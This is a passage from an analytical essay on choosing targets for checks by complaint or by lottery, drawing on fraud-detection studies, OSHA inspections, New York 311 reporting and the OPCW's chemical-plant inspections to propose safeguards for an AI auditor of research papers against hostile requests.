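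*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994), a comment on this model, lists three reasons to believe a complaint: the person spent money or effort to make it, would suffer for lying, or wants the same thing as the overseer. A company that spends $100,000 on a complaint presumably expects to gain more than that, so the overseer at least learns that the decision matters to the company. The overseer can't learn this from a complaint that a chatbot wrote in two minutes.

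Selection by complaint also depends on someone responding to the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that researchers knew far less about when individual legislators intervene than about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies.

### How frauds come to light

Some of the best evidence for relying on people already close to the target comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee known as the whistleblower.

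Employees revealed 17 percent of the frauds, the media 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside investigator has to search for it.

Money also encourages people to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Such cases are more common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But speaking up is risky. Of the employees who were named in these cases, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

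Patrols may still be useful. Auditors, the SEC and industry regulators together revealed 30 percent of the frauds, more than employees did, though some of the industry regulators may have been acting on complaints.

More recent figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, whose *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, from 143 countries and territories. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses*, 43 percent of the frauds came to light after a tip. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, and that 55 percent of the tips came from employees.

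Neither study could include frauds that nobody discovered. The ACFE figures also give the share of frauds that tips revealed, not the share of tips that revealed a fraud. Suppose a company receives 1,000 tips and carries out ten audits in a year. If the tips uncover ten frauds and the audits uncover three, tips account for 77 percent of the frauds, but the average audit uncovered 30 times as many frauds as the average tip. An agency deciding how to use its next 200 checks needs to know how many frauds each kind of check is likely to uncover.

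### What complaints found at American workplaces

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, inspects some workplaces because of complaints and plans other inspections itself, choosing workplaces with high injury rates. *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (GAO, 2004) reports that inspectors found serious violations at 50 percent of the 17,478 workplaces they visited because of complaints, and at 46 percent of the 41,932 they had planned to visit. Complaints therefore led inspectors to serious violations slightly more often than a simple form of risk-scored selection did, and the difference would probably have been larger with random selection.

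However, complaint inspections took 29.7 hours on average, compared with 18.1 for planned ones. In 1,000 hours, inspectors would therefore find serious violations at about 17 workplaces by following complaints and at about 25 by following the plan. Complaint inspections took longer partly because more of them concerned health hazards, which required inspectors to collect and test samples.

Inspectors also found different hazards on complaint visits than on planned ones. The two rules they cited most often on planned visits, which covered scaffolds and fall protection, ranked 18th and 25th on complaint visits. Some of this difference may reflect which industries OSHA planned to visit, but an agency that acted only on complaints would probably have found fewer of these hazards.

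The 50 percent figure also depended on OSHA's filtering. In 1975 doctors and officials learned that about 70 workers at a Virginia company had high levels of the pesticide Kepone in their blood. A former employee had complained to OSHA, which gave the matter low priority and did not inspect. After the scandal OSHA tried to inspect virtually every complaint, even anonymous ones, and soon had an overwhelming backlog. LegiStorm's *How Effective Are OSHA's Complaint Procedures?* (1979) summarises a federal review of this period, which found that most of the complaints it examined came from lower-risk industries and didn't appear to concern serious hazards. Since 1996 OSHA has handled most less serious complaints by phone and fax, which takes 1.4 hours on average. The officials who sort the complaints therefore choose many of the targets.

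Some officials told GAO that disgruntled former employees exaggerated hazards and that companies filed complaints to disrupt their competitors' work. But one state lets its managers refuse complaints made to harass an employer, and an official there said they seldom saw such complaints.

It is less clear which kind of check improves later behaviour more. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) describes an argument by Steele, a critic of complaint-led enforcement, about the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American laws against job discrimination. Steele observes that businesses were 70 percent more likely to comply in future after a compliance audit by the commission than after an investigation of an individual complaint. But unless the audited businesses were chosen at random, the two groups may have differed from the start.

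### Who complains and who stays silent

New York City residents make more than 3 million reports a year to 311, a service for problems such as potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may put up with problems without reporting them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart by using repeated reports about the same problem. The first report establishes that the problem exists. They then count the further reports that arrive before the city inspects it, or before a fixed period ends:

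reporting rate = further reports / days of waiting

Suppose 100 fallen branches in one neighbourhood each wait ten days after the first report, and residents make 300 further reports in that time. The rate is 300/1,000, or 0.3 reports per branch per day, so the average delay before the first report is 1/0.3, or 3.3 days. If residents of another neighbourhood make only 100 further reports about the same number of branches over the same wait, the rate is 0.1 and the average delay is ten days. This simple version of the method assumes that people report at a steady rate however many others have already done so. Liu and colleagues tested their estimates against storms, because they knew roughly when those had brought trees down.

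After adjusting for the type of problem, the study found that people reported tree problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting tended to be faster in places with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population. People also reported dangerous problems faster than trivial ones, which is a point in favour of selection by complaint.

*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compares 9.6 million complaints about conditions in a city with about a million inspections that no complaint had triggered, such as the city's routine street ratings. Neighbourhoods in worse condition made more complaints, but among neighbourhoods in the same condition, richer and whiter ones made more. Predictions based on both complaints and inspections correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection ratings as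 predictions based on complaints alone.

Not everyone without heating complains. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found more complaints about heat and hot water where rents, incomes and education levels were higher. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) therefore describes the number of complaints as a measure of people's capacity to file them. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a similar pattern in a national set of Chinese environmental complaints, where the number varied with income and internet access.

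Fear keeps many workers from complaining. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers and found that 38 percent had experienced violations of labour standards, such as unpaid overtime. Only 26.5 percent of those workers complained, mostly to their managers, and 1.4 percent reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Out of every 1,000 workers, about 380 experienced a violation, 100 complained to anyone and five complained to the government. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that differences in compliance explain only a small part of why some industries draw more complaints than others.

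When workers don't complain, hazards can get worse as well as go unnoticed. Grittner and Johnson (2020) found that OSHA generally receives more complaints about more hazardous workplaces, but that the relationship reverses at workplaces with larger shares of Hispanic workers. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), they studied Secure Communities, a programme through which local jails helped the federal government find immigrants to deport. When a county joined, complaints from workplaces with Hispanic workers fell and injuries rose. The most likely explanation is that employers spent less on safety because they expected fewer complaints. If inspections had been assigned at random, an employer's chance of being inspected would have stayed the same.

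### Hidden harms and organised complainants

Victims can complain only after they notice the harm and work out who caused it. A tenant without heating does both within a day, but a family with lead in its tap water may do neither for years. Hidden rankings also help explain why New York City received so few complaints about its hiring law. Errors in research can be just as hard for their victims to see. If a mistake in an economics paper leads to a bad tax, the people who pay the tax will probably never read the paper, while the author's opponents may read it closely.

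Small harms to many people also attract few complaints. Suppose a decision costs a million bus passengers $1 each and gives 20 bus companies $50,000 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company can afford a lawyer and no passenger has reason to spend an hour complaining. Bawn describes a similar imbalance between organised producers and unorganised consumers, and between existing firms and firms that want to enter the market. The organised side already has the expertise to understand a technical decision, while the other side has to pay for it.

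Organisation can also help people with little power. Weil and colleagues found that union workers were about eight times as likely as non-union workers to take a complaint to the government. An organised group also has a reputation to protect, so it may be more careful about accuracy than a stranger. But if inspectors respond to complaints and most complaints come from unions, workplaces without a union will get less attention, even if conditions there are worse.

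Whoever designs a complaints procedure can use it to influence who gets scrutinised. Bawn notes that Congress can make it easier for the groups it favours to reach an agency. A government could do this without naming a target, for example by accepting complaints only from registered associations.

Officials who fear complaints may also become too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as an example, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry excessively about being investigated. A police officer can avoid most complaints by rarely stopping anyone, even people the officer should stop.

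### Two hundred checks of 10,000 targets

Suppose 100 of 10,000 targets have a serious fault, and a checker that makes no mistakes has time for 200 checks. If it picks targets at random, it will find two of the serious faults on average and has a 13 percent chance of finding none. If it checks 200 different targets that outsiders request, and 30 percent of those have a serious fault, it will find 60.

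Now suppose half the requests are hostile. The hostile ones all concern one group of 1,000 targets, such as economists of one political leaning, and 1 percent of this group has a grave fault, the same as in any other group. The 100 honest requests find 30 grave faults, and the 100 hostile ones find one by chance. The total of 31 is still about 15 times as many as the lottery finds.

Suppose also that 70 percent of the members of any group have some minor fault. The 200 checks then find about 140 minor faults under either rule. The lottery would find about 14 of these in the attacked group, in proportion to its size. If selection is by complaint and half the requests are hostile, the hostile requests produce 70 minor findings about the group that an enemy can publicise. Honest requests add seven more, for a total of 77, compared with 63 among the other 9,000 targets. Under selection by complaint,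 a member of the group is therefore 11 times as likely as anyone else to have a minor fault exposed.

| Rule | Grave faults found | Minor faults found in the attacked group | Minor faults found in everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2 | 14 | 126 |
| Requests, none hostile | 60 | 14 | 126 |
| Requests, 20% hostile | 48 | 39 | 101 |
| Requests, 50% hostile | 31 | 77 | 63 |
| Requests, 80% hostile | 14 | 115 | 25 |
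| Requests, 90% hostile | 8 | 127 | 13 |
| Requests, all hostile | 2 | 140 | 0 |

Anyone who cares only about grave faults should prefer requests unless every one of them is hostile. Anyone who also cares about the attacked group has to decide how the two kinds of finding compare. Let h be the hostile share, V the value of finding a grave fault, and D the harm from each extra minor finding in the attacked group. Compared with the lottery, requests find 58(1 − h) more grave faults and 126h more minor faults in that group, so requests are better when

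58(1 − h) × V > 126h × D

This gives no credit for the minor findings that everyone else escapes. If V equals D, following requests is better than random selection as long as fewer than 32 percent of the requests are hostile. The limit rises to 82 percent if V is ten times D, and to 98 percent if it is 100 times D. When the grave fault is a cracked bridge and the minor one is a missing form, it makes sense to follow requests even if most of them come from enemies. The case for following requests is weaker in published research, where a critic can damage an author's reputation by pointing out many small errors.

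The result also depends on how much honest requesters know. When V is ten times D, the limit falls from 82 to 39 percent if only 5 percent of their requests point at a grave fault, instead of 30 percent.

Random selection compares better with complaints when the checker can make many checks. Suppose outsiders can't see 40 of the 100 grave faults. Honest requests can then point to at most 60, however many checks the checker makes. Random selection would find 60 on average with 6,000 checks, and more with 7,000. With only 200 checks a year, though, it would take 50 years on average to reach any particular hidden fault.

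In practice, the checker knows few of these numbers. When half the requests are hostile, it sees only that 31 of the 200 checks, or 15.5 percent, found a grave fault. It would see the same result if every request were honest and 15.5 percent of them were right. It would need a random sample to learn that only 1 percent of all targets have a grave fault.

Complaints that inspectors can't verify aren't necessarily hostile either. In the Chinese data that *Automated Call for Action* cites, inspectors couldn't verify about a quarter of the complaints, but smoke may have cleared before they arrived. OSHA gave GAO a similar explanation for construction sites, where a dangerous job may be over within days.

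Hostile requests can also be right. A fired accountant, for example, may know where the false invoices are. If half of all requests were hostile and a tenth of those pointed at grave faults, the total would rise from 31 to 40. The checker could ask people about their motives, but someone with a grudge has good reason to claim to be a concerned citizen.

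## Rules that combine requests, lotteries and safeguards

A checker can take requests and still leave part of the choice to chance. The most fully developed example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans such weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some factories chosen by lottery, but any member country can also demand an inspection of a place it suspects.

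### A weighted lottery for chemical plants

Many ordinary factories could be converted to make nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* therefore requires countries to declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that aren't on the treaty's lists. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, counted 4,278 such sites open to inspection and 169 inspections planned for 2015, so the average site had about a 4 percent chance of being inspected that year.

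The chances are not equal. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) gives each site a score:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons, and 1 otherwise. A is 1, or lower if inspectors have visited in the past ten years. A site with four plants and the highest value for everything else scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176, while a site with one small plant and a harmless product may score 1.

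Half of a site's chance depends on these scores. The other half spreads visits among countries. For that half, a country with n sites gets 1 + √n/2 points, which its sites share equally. A country with 100 sites gets 6 points and one with four sites gets 2, so in this half each of the four sites has about eight times the chance of each of the 100.

The OPCW also reserves shares of the visits for different groups of sites. In 2015 it set aside 20 percent for sites it had already inspected. Of the rest, 85 percent went to the top-scoring third of each country's uninspected sites, 10 percent to the middle third and 5 percent to the bottom third. A factory with a low score or a past inspection can therefore still be visited.

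Inspectors may visit a site at most twice a year. A country can receive at most three of these visits plus 5 percent of its number of declared sites, and never more than 20. A few countries have hundreds of sites, and when one of them reaches its cap, the OPCW moves the extra visits to other countries. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that high-scoring sites made up 22 percent of those eligible for 2022 but 40 percent of the planned inspections. The plan covered 42 of the 79 countries with eligible sites.

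The lottery relies on what countries declare, and a cheat could exploit this. An owner who reported 11,000 tonnes instead of 9,000 would cut the site's score by two-thirds. A secret plant would not be in the draw.

### What became of the members' proposals

The treaty lists three things that should influence the lottery: a fair geographical spread, the information the OPCW holds, and proposals by member states. The OPCW has used the first two. Its 2011 rules leave out members' proposals, so they are officially an interim measure until members agree on a permanent method. The OPCW still called them interim in 2023.

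Members had a design that included proposals. According to a 2004 American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published, Switzerland and the United States suggested a formula that combined all three factors. The cable reports that a workshop helped diplomats, most of whom had no technical training, understand the mathematics, but that "serious political issues" remained.

One likely worry is that allies would gang up on a rival. Suppose each of the 79 countries could give ten points to sites it wanted inspected, and these points determined a third of the probability in each draw. If 20 allies put all their points on one rival's factory, it would have an 8 percent chance of being selected in each draw. Over 169 draws it would almost certainly be selected at least once, so the allies could in effect order an inspection.

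Limiting the effect of proposals could prevent this. If they could at most double a site's ordinary chance of inspection, the same campaign would raise that chance from 4 to 8 percent for the whole year. But a country with good evidence against a factory would also be limited to 8 percent, so it would need another way to get an inspection.

### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. A country with milder doubts can ask the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to get an explanation from the other country, which then has ten days to reply.

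A country that wants an inspection has to explain what it suspects and why. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request is complete and notifies the other country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request, because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Most matters of substance need only two-thirds, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

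The rule makes it hard for a guilty country's friends to protect it, but it also gives an innocent country less protection, because 11 members can let an abusive request through by withholding their votes. The treaty therefore has safeguards for later stages. The accused country can shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors send their factual report to every member, and both countries can comment. The council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the right to ask. If it finds abuse, it must consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

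### Why nobody has asked

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no country had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Tucker noted in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations but had not requested an inspection of any of them.

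Tucker gives several reasons. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and inspectors who go to the wrong building will find nothing. The accused country can retaliate by demanding a visit to one of the accuser's sensitive sites. The council might block the request, and even a successful one could damage relations. Tucker also thought the procedure would become politically harder to use the longer it went unused.

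Countries have found other ways to get help from inspectors. The OPCW has run special missions in Syria and others in countries including Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine, in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. It also trains for challenge inspections, but 51 members have not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use.

No country has ever made a request, so the absence of abuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The council has never had to decide within 12 hours whether a request is abusive, and nobody knows how well it would do. The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a country with a secret plant can't be sure that its rivals will never request an inspection. But Tucker's reasons suggest that the drawbacks of making a request also deter honest accusers.

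Almost none of these deterrents apply to someone who asks an AI auditor to check a rival's paper. The request may take a minute, and the rival may never find out who made it. An AI auditor is therefore more likely to get too many requests than too few, and no committee could vote on a thousand of them every month. The auditor needs rules that don't depend on judging each requester's motives.

### Reserving a share for chance

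The simplest such rule reserves part of the checking for a lottery. The auditor fixes the share in advance, say 20 percent, and draws those targets from its whole list in a way that outsiders can verify. It gives them the same check as other targets and publishes the results. Flooding the auditor with requests doesn't affect this share, and its results show how common each fault is. But managers might shrink the share in a busy month, so its size should be in the auditor's public rules.

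But most of these checks find nothing serious. An agency can reduce the number of such checks by drawing riskier targets more often, while still giving everyone a known chance of being selected. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this idea with the IRS, which normally keeps its random audits separate from its risk-scored ones. They asked whether a single learning system could both estimate unpaid tax and help to collect it.

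A system that learns from its own checks has to divide them between targeting, or checking where it expects to find the most, and exploration, or checking elsewhere to learn whether it is wrong. In the team's method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, a model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover, and the program sorts the returns into bins with similar predictions. For each audit, it draws a bin, favouring those with higher predictions, then picks a return at random from that bin. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions, and another guarantees every bin a minimum chance of being drawn.

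Because the agency knows each case's chance of being checked, it can correct for checking some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 papers, of which 100 look risky. It checks 50 of the risky papers and finds 20 faulty, then checks 45 of the other 900 and finds four faulty. Each faulty paper in the risky group represents two, and each one in the other group represents 20, so the estimate is 20 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 120 faulty papers, or 12 percent. Without the correction, the estimate would be 24 out of 95, or about 25 percent.

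Henderson and colleagues simulated the rules using results from real random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 600 audits a year. The table shows the total tax each rule would have found and how well it estimated the average unpaid tax.

| Rule | Tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
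| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The new method found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its estimates were right on average. But with a spread of 31 percent, any single estimate could be far off. In the example above, one more faulty paper among the 45 would have raised the estimate from 12 to 14 percent. A gentler setting reduced the spread to 24.5 percent but found $1 million less tax.

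Reserving a share of audits for random selection did almost as well as the new method and is much easier to explain, which matters if the public has to trust it. The program's estimate in the table used only the random audits, so it was unbiased but noisy.

Exploration can also burden one group more than others. Another rule the team tried gave extra weight to returns for which the model's predictions were uncertain. This led to more audits of people with high incomes, whose returns are hard to predict, without finding more tax.

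A determined abuser would try to influence the predictions. If the model counts complaints as a sign of risk, 500 false complaints could move a target into the top bin. The target would then be no more likely to be drawn than anyone else in that bin, which limits the damage. But the method can also be set to audit the very highest predictions without a draw, which would let the abuser guarantee an audit. An auditor that accepts outside complaints should switch off that setting or keep complaints out of the model.

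### Matched blind checks

A random sample shows what is normal for the whole population, but the target of a campaign may be unusual, for example because it has far more tables than most papers. Matched checks allow for this. For every nominated paper, the auditor picks, say, three others from the same field and year with a similar number of tables and equally open data. It removes the authors' names, shuffles the four papers and checks them using the same instructions, model and number of runs. Nothing given to the software or to the people who review its findings should show which paper was nominated. The auditor then publishes all four results together.

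Three matches are much more informative about common faults than rare ones. Schwartz and colleagues found discrepancies in 78 percent of economics articles or their appendices. At that rate, the chance that all three matches have none is about 1 percent, so readers would nearly always see that the target's discrepancy is ordinary. If a fault affects only one paper in ten, all three matches will be free of it 73 percent of the time, and an unlucky author will look worse than their peers. For rare faults, the auditor has to combine results from many sets before drawing conclusions about anyone.

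An abuser might try to choose the matches, for example by comparing an opponent's boldest paper with three cautious ones. Choosing matches by a published formula, with a lottery to settle ties, prevents this. The abuser might also request instructions that fit only the target, such as a search for a disputed assumption that the author often makes. Requesters should therefore be able to submit evidence but not write the instructions. Blinding is also imperfect, because a language model may recognise a famous paper without its authors' names.

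The auditor has to pick the matches before it knows whether the nominated paper has a fault, and it has to publish the sets in which the nominated paper was clean as well as the others. Checking the matches only after finding a fault in the nominated paper would save effort, but it would bias the comparison. Suppose 30 percent of all papers have a certain fault. Every nominated paper in the published sets would have it, compared with 30 percent of the matches, even if the nominated papers were no worse than average.

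This burdens researchers whose matched papers are audited, though nobody accused them of anything. The auditor can tell them privately about minor mistakes and publish only the totals. But if it finds a grave error in a matched paper, staying silent would be hard to justify while naming the nominated author for the same kind of error.

### Separating requesters, checkers and punishers

In a challenge inspection, one country makes the accusation, the OPCW's staff inspect, and the council judges. The accusing country can't join the inspection. It may send an observer only if the accused country agrees, but the final report records any refusal. Section 7217 of the American tax code has a similar aim and bars the president from requesting audits of particular taxpayers.

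For an AI auditor, this would mean that people who nominate a target don't see the results early or influence the grading. The staff who run the checks would report their findings, and somebody else, such as a journal or an employer, would decide on any penalty. A donor who wanted to hurt an economist could still fund the auditor and nominate targets through friends, so the auditor needs to disclose its funders. Publishing a finding that names the author can also be a punishment in itself, whatever the journal decides later.

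Separation takes time because each body has to read the file again. It can also lose information. A nurse who knows which operations her hospital made up could guide an investigator through the records, but a rule against contact with requesters would prevent this. The auditor could let her answer questions through a third person who doesn't run the check.

### Request logs and limits

Requests in a public log are numbered in order, so readers would notice a gap if somebody removed one. A regular requester keeps the same code name, so readers can see, for example, that R-117 has asked for checks on 40 papers by the same three economists.

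A campaign could also turn the log into a weapon by filing 300 requests about an author and then announcing that 300 people had questioned the author's work. To prevent this, the auditor could publish the target's name only with the result, and count all requests about one paper as a single case.

Complainants also risk being identified. If only five people could have known about a false invoice, a log entry that describes it may identify the accountant who reported it, even if the entry uses a code name for her. The auditor could publish a vaguer entry to protect her, but that would make it harder for readers to spot a campaign.

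Limits on requests stop one angry person from filling the queue. If each verified person can have two open requests, someone who wants 200 papers checked has to recruit 99 others. That isn't difficult for a politician with a million followers, so it also helps to limit how often the auditor checks the same target, as the OPCW does with factories and countries. With a limit of two papers per author per month, an author faces at most two checks a month whether three people or 3,000 request them.

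Such a limit would also protect authors who commit fraud. An author with 30 fabricated papers would be safe from a full review for more than a year. The auditor could lift the limit once it has confirmed a serious fault, and let its own staff choose which of the author's papers to check next.

### Replies and repeatable audits

Before publishing its findings, the auditor sends them to the target with the evidence and allows perhaps 14 days for a reply. The auditor corrects any mistakes the target points out and publishes the reply beside the remaining findings. This would catch many false alarms, because authors know their own data.

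The right to reply can become a burden. The audit of Saez and Zucman listed 2,035 problems, and replying to all of them at an hour each would take one person 51 weeks of full-time work. Replying only to the 147 problems rated serious would take less than four weeks. An auditor should therefore ask for replies only to findings it intends to publish by name, and count a mistake repeated in several papers as one finding.

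Two weeks' notice also gives a dishonest target time to delete files or threaten a whistleblower. The auditor should save copies of the evidence before notifying the target. If the fault could hurt people soon, as a wrong drug dose could, the auditor should publish a warning at once and add the target's reply later.

The auditor would also publish its code, instructions, model version and raw results so that outsiders can repeat the audit. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the auditor should run each check several times and report how often the fault appeared. If it wants people to be able to repeat the audit in ten years, it should use a model they can download and keep, because AI companies retire old models.

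A one-sided audit can easily pass this test, since anyone who repeats it will find the same faults in the same people's work. But critics can then run the same software on the other side's work. Sharing the software also lets targets learn what the auditor looks for, and they may fix only that. If some of the data is confidential, only an approved reviewer could repeat the checks that use it.

### A month with 1,000 checks

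Suppose an AI auditor can check 1,000 papers a month. Honest readers nominate 500 papers, of which 20 percent have a serious fault. A campaign sends 1,000 requests about 100 papers by one group of economists. Of those papers, 1 percent have a serious fault, the same rate as among papers in general. After the auditor merges the campaign's duplicate requests, it has 600 nominated papers. If it can't check them all, it chooses among them by lottery.

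| Plan | Random checks | Nominated papers | Matched papers | Grave faults found | Campaign's papers checked on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All requests, no matches | 400 | 600 | 0 | 105 | 100 |
| One match each | 200 | 400 | 400 | 73 | 67 |
| Three matches each | 200 | 200 | 600 | 42 | 33 |

With three matches for each nominated paper, the auditor finds 63 fewer grave faults a month than it would by checking every request without matches. It still finds four times as many as a lottery would. One match is a reasonable compromise if the auditor adds up the results over several months. A limit of two papers per author would weaken the campaign further. If 20 economists had each written five of the 100 papers, only 40 could enter the draw.

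After a year, the auditor will also have 2,400 randomly chosen papers on file. It can use some of these as matches at no extra cost, as long as it hasn't changed the model or the instructions since checking them.

More checks would remove most of the trade-off. Bianchi and colleagues paid at most 50 cents a paper, and at that price another 1,000 checks would cost no more than $500. The auditor could then check all 600 nominated papers, two matched papers for each, and 200 random papers, and find about 115 grave faults. Finding people to confirm those faults would be harder than paying for the checks.

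The safeguards also slow the auditor down. If it collects requests for 30 days, takes five days to check the papers and allows 14 for replies, an error reported on the first day will stay public and uncorrected for seven weeks. Under the plan with three matches, two-thirds of honest requesters would not get their paper checked that month. An urgent queue would help some of them, but the campaign would claim its requests were urgent too, so the auditor would have to ask for evidence of immediate harm before letting anyone skip the draw.
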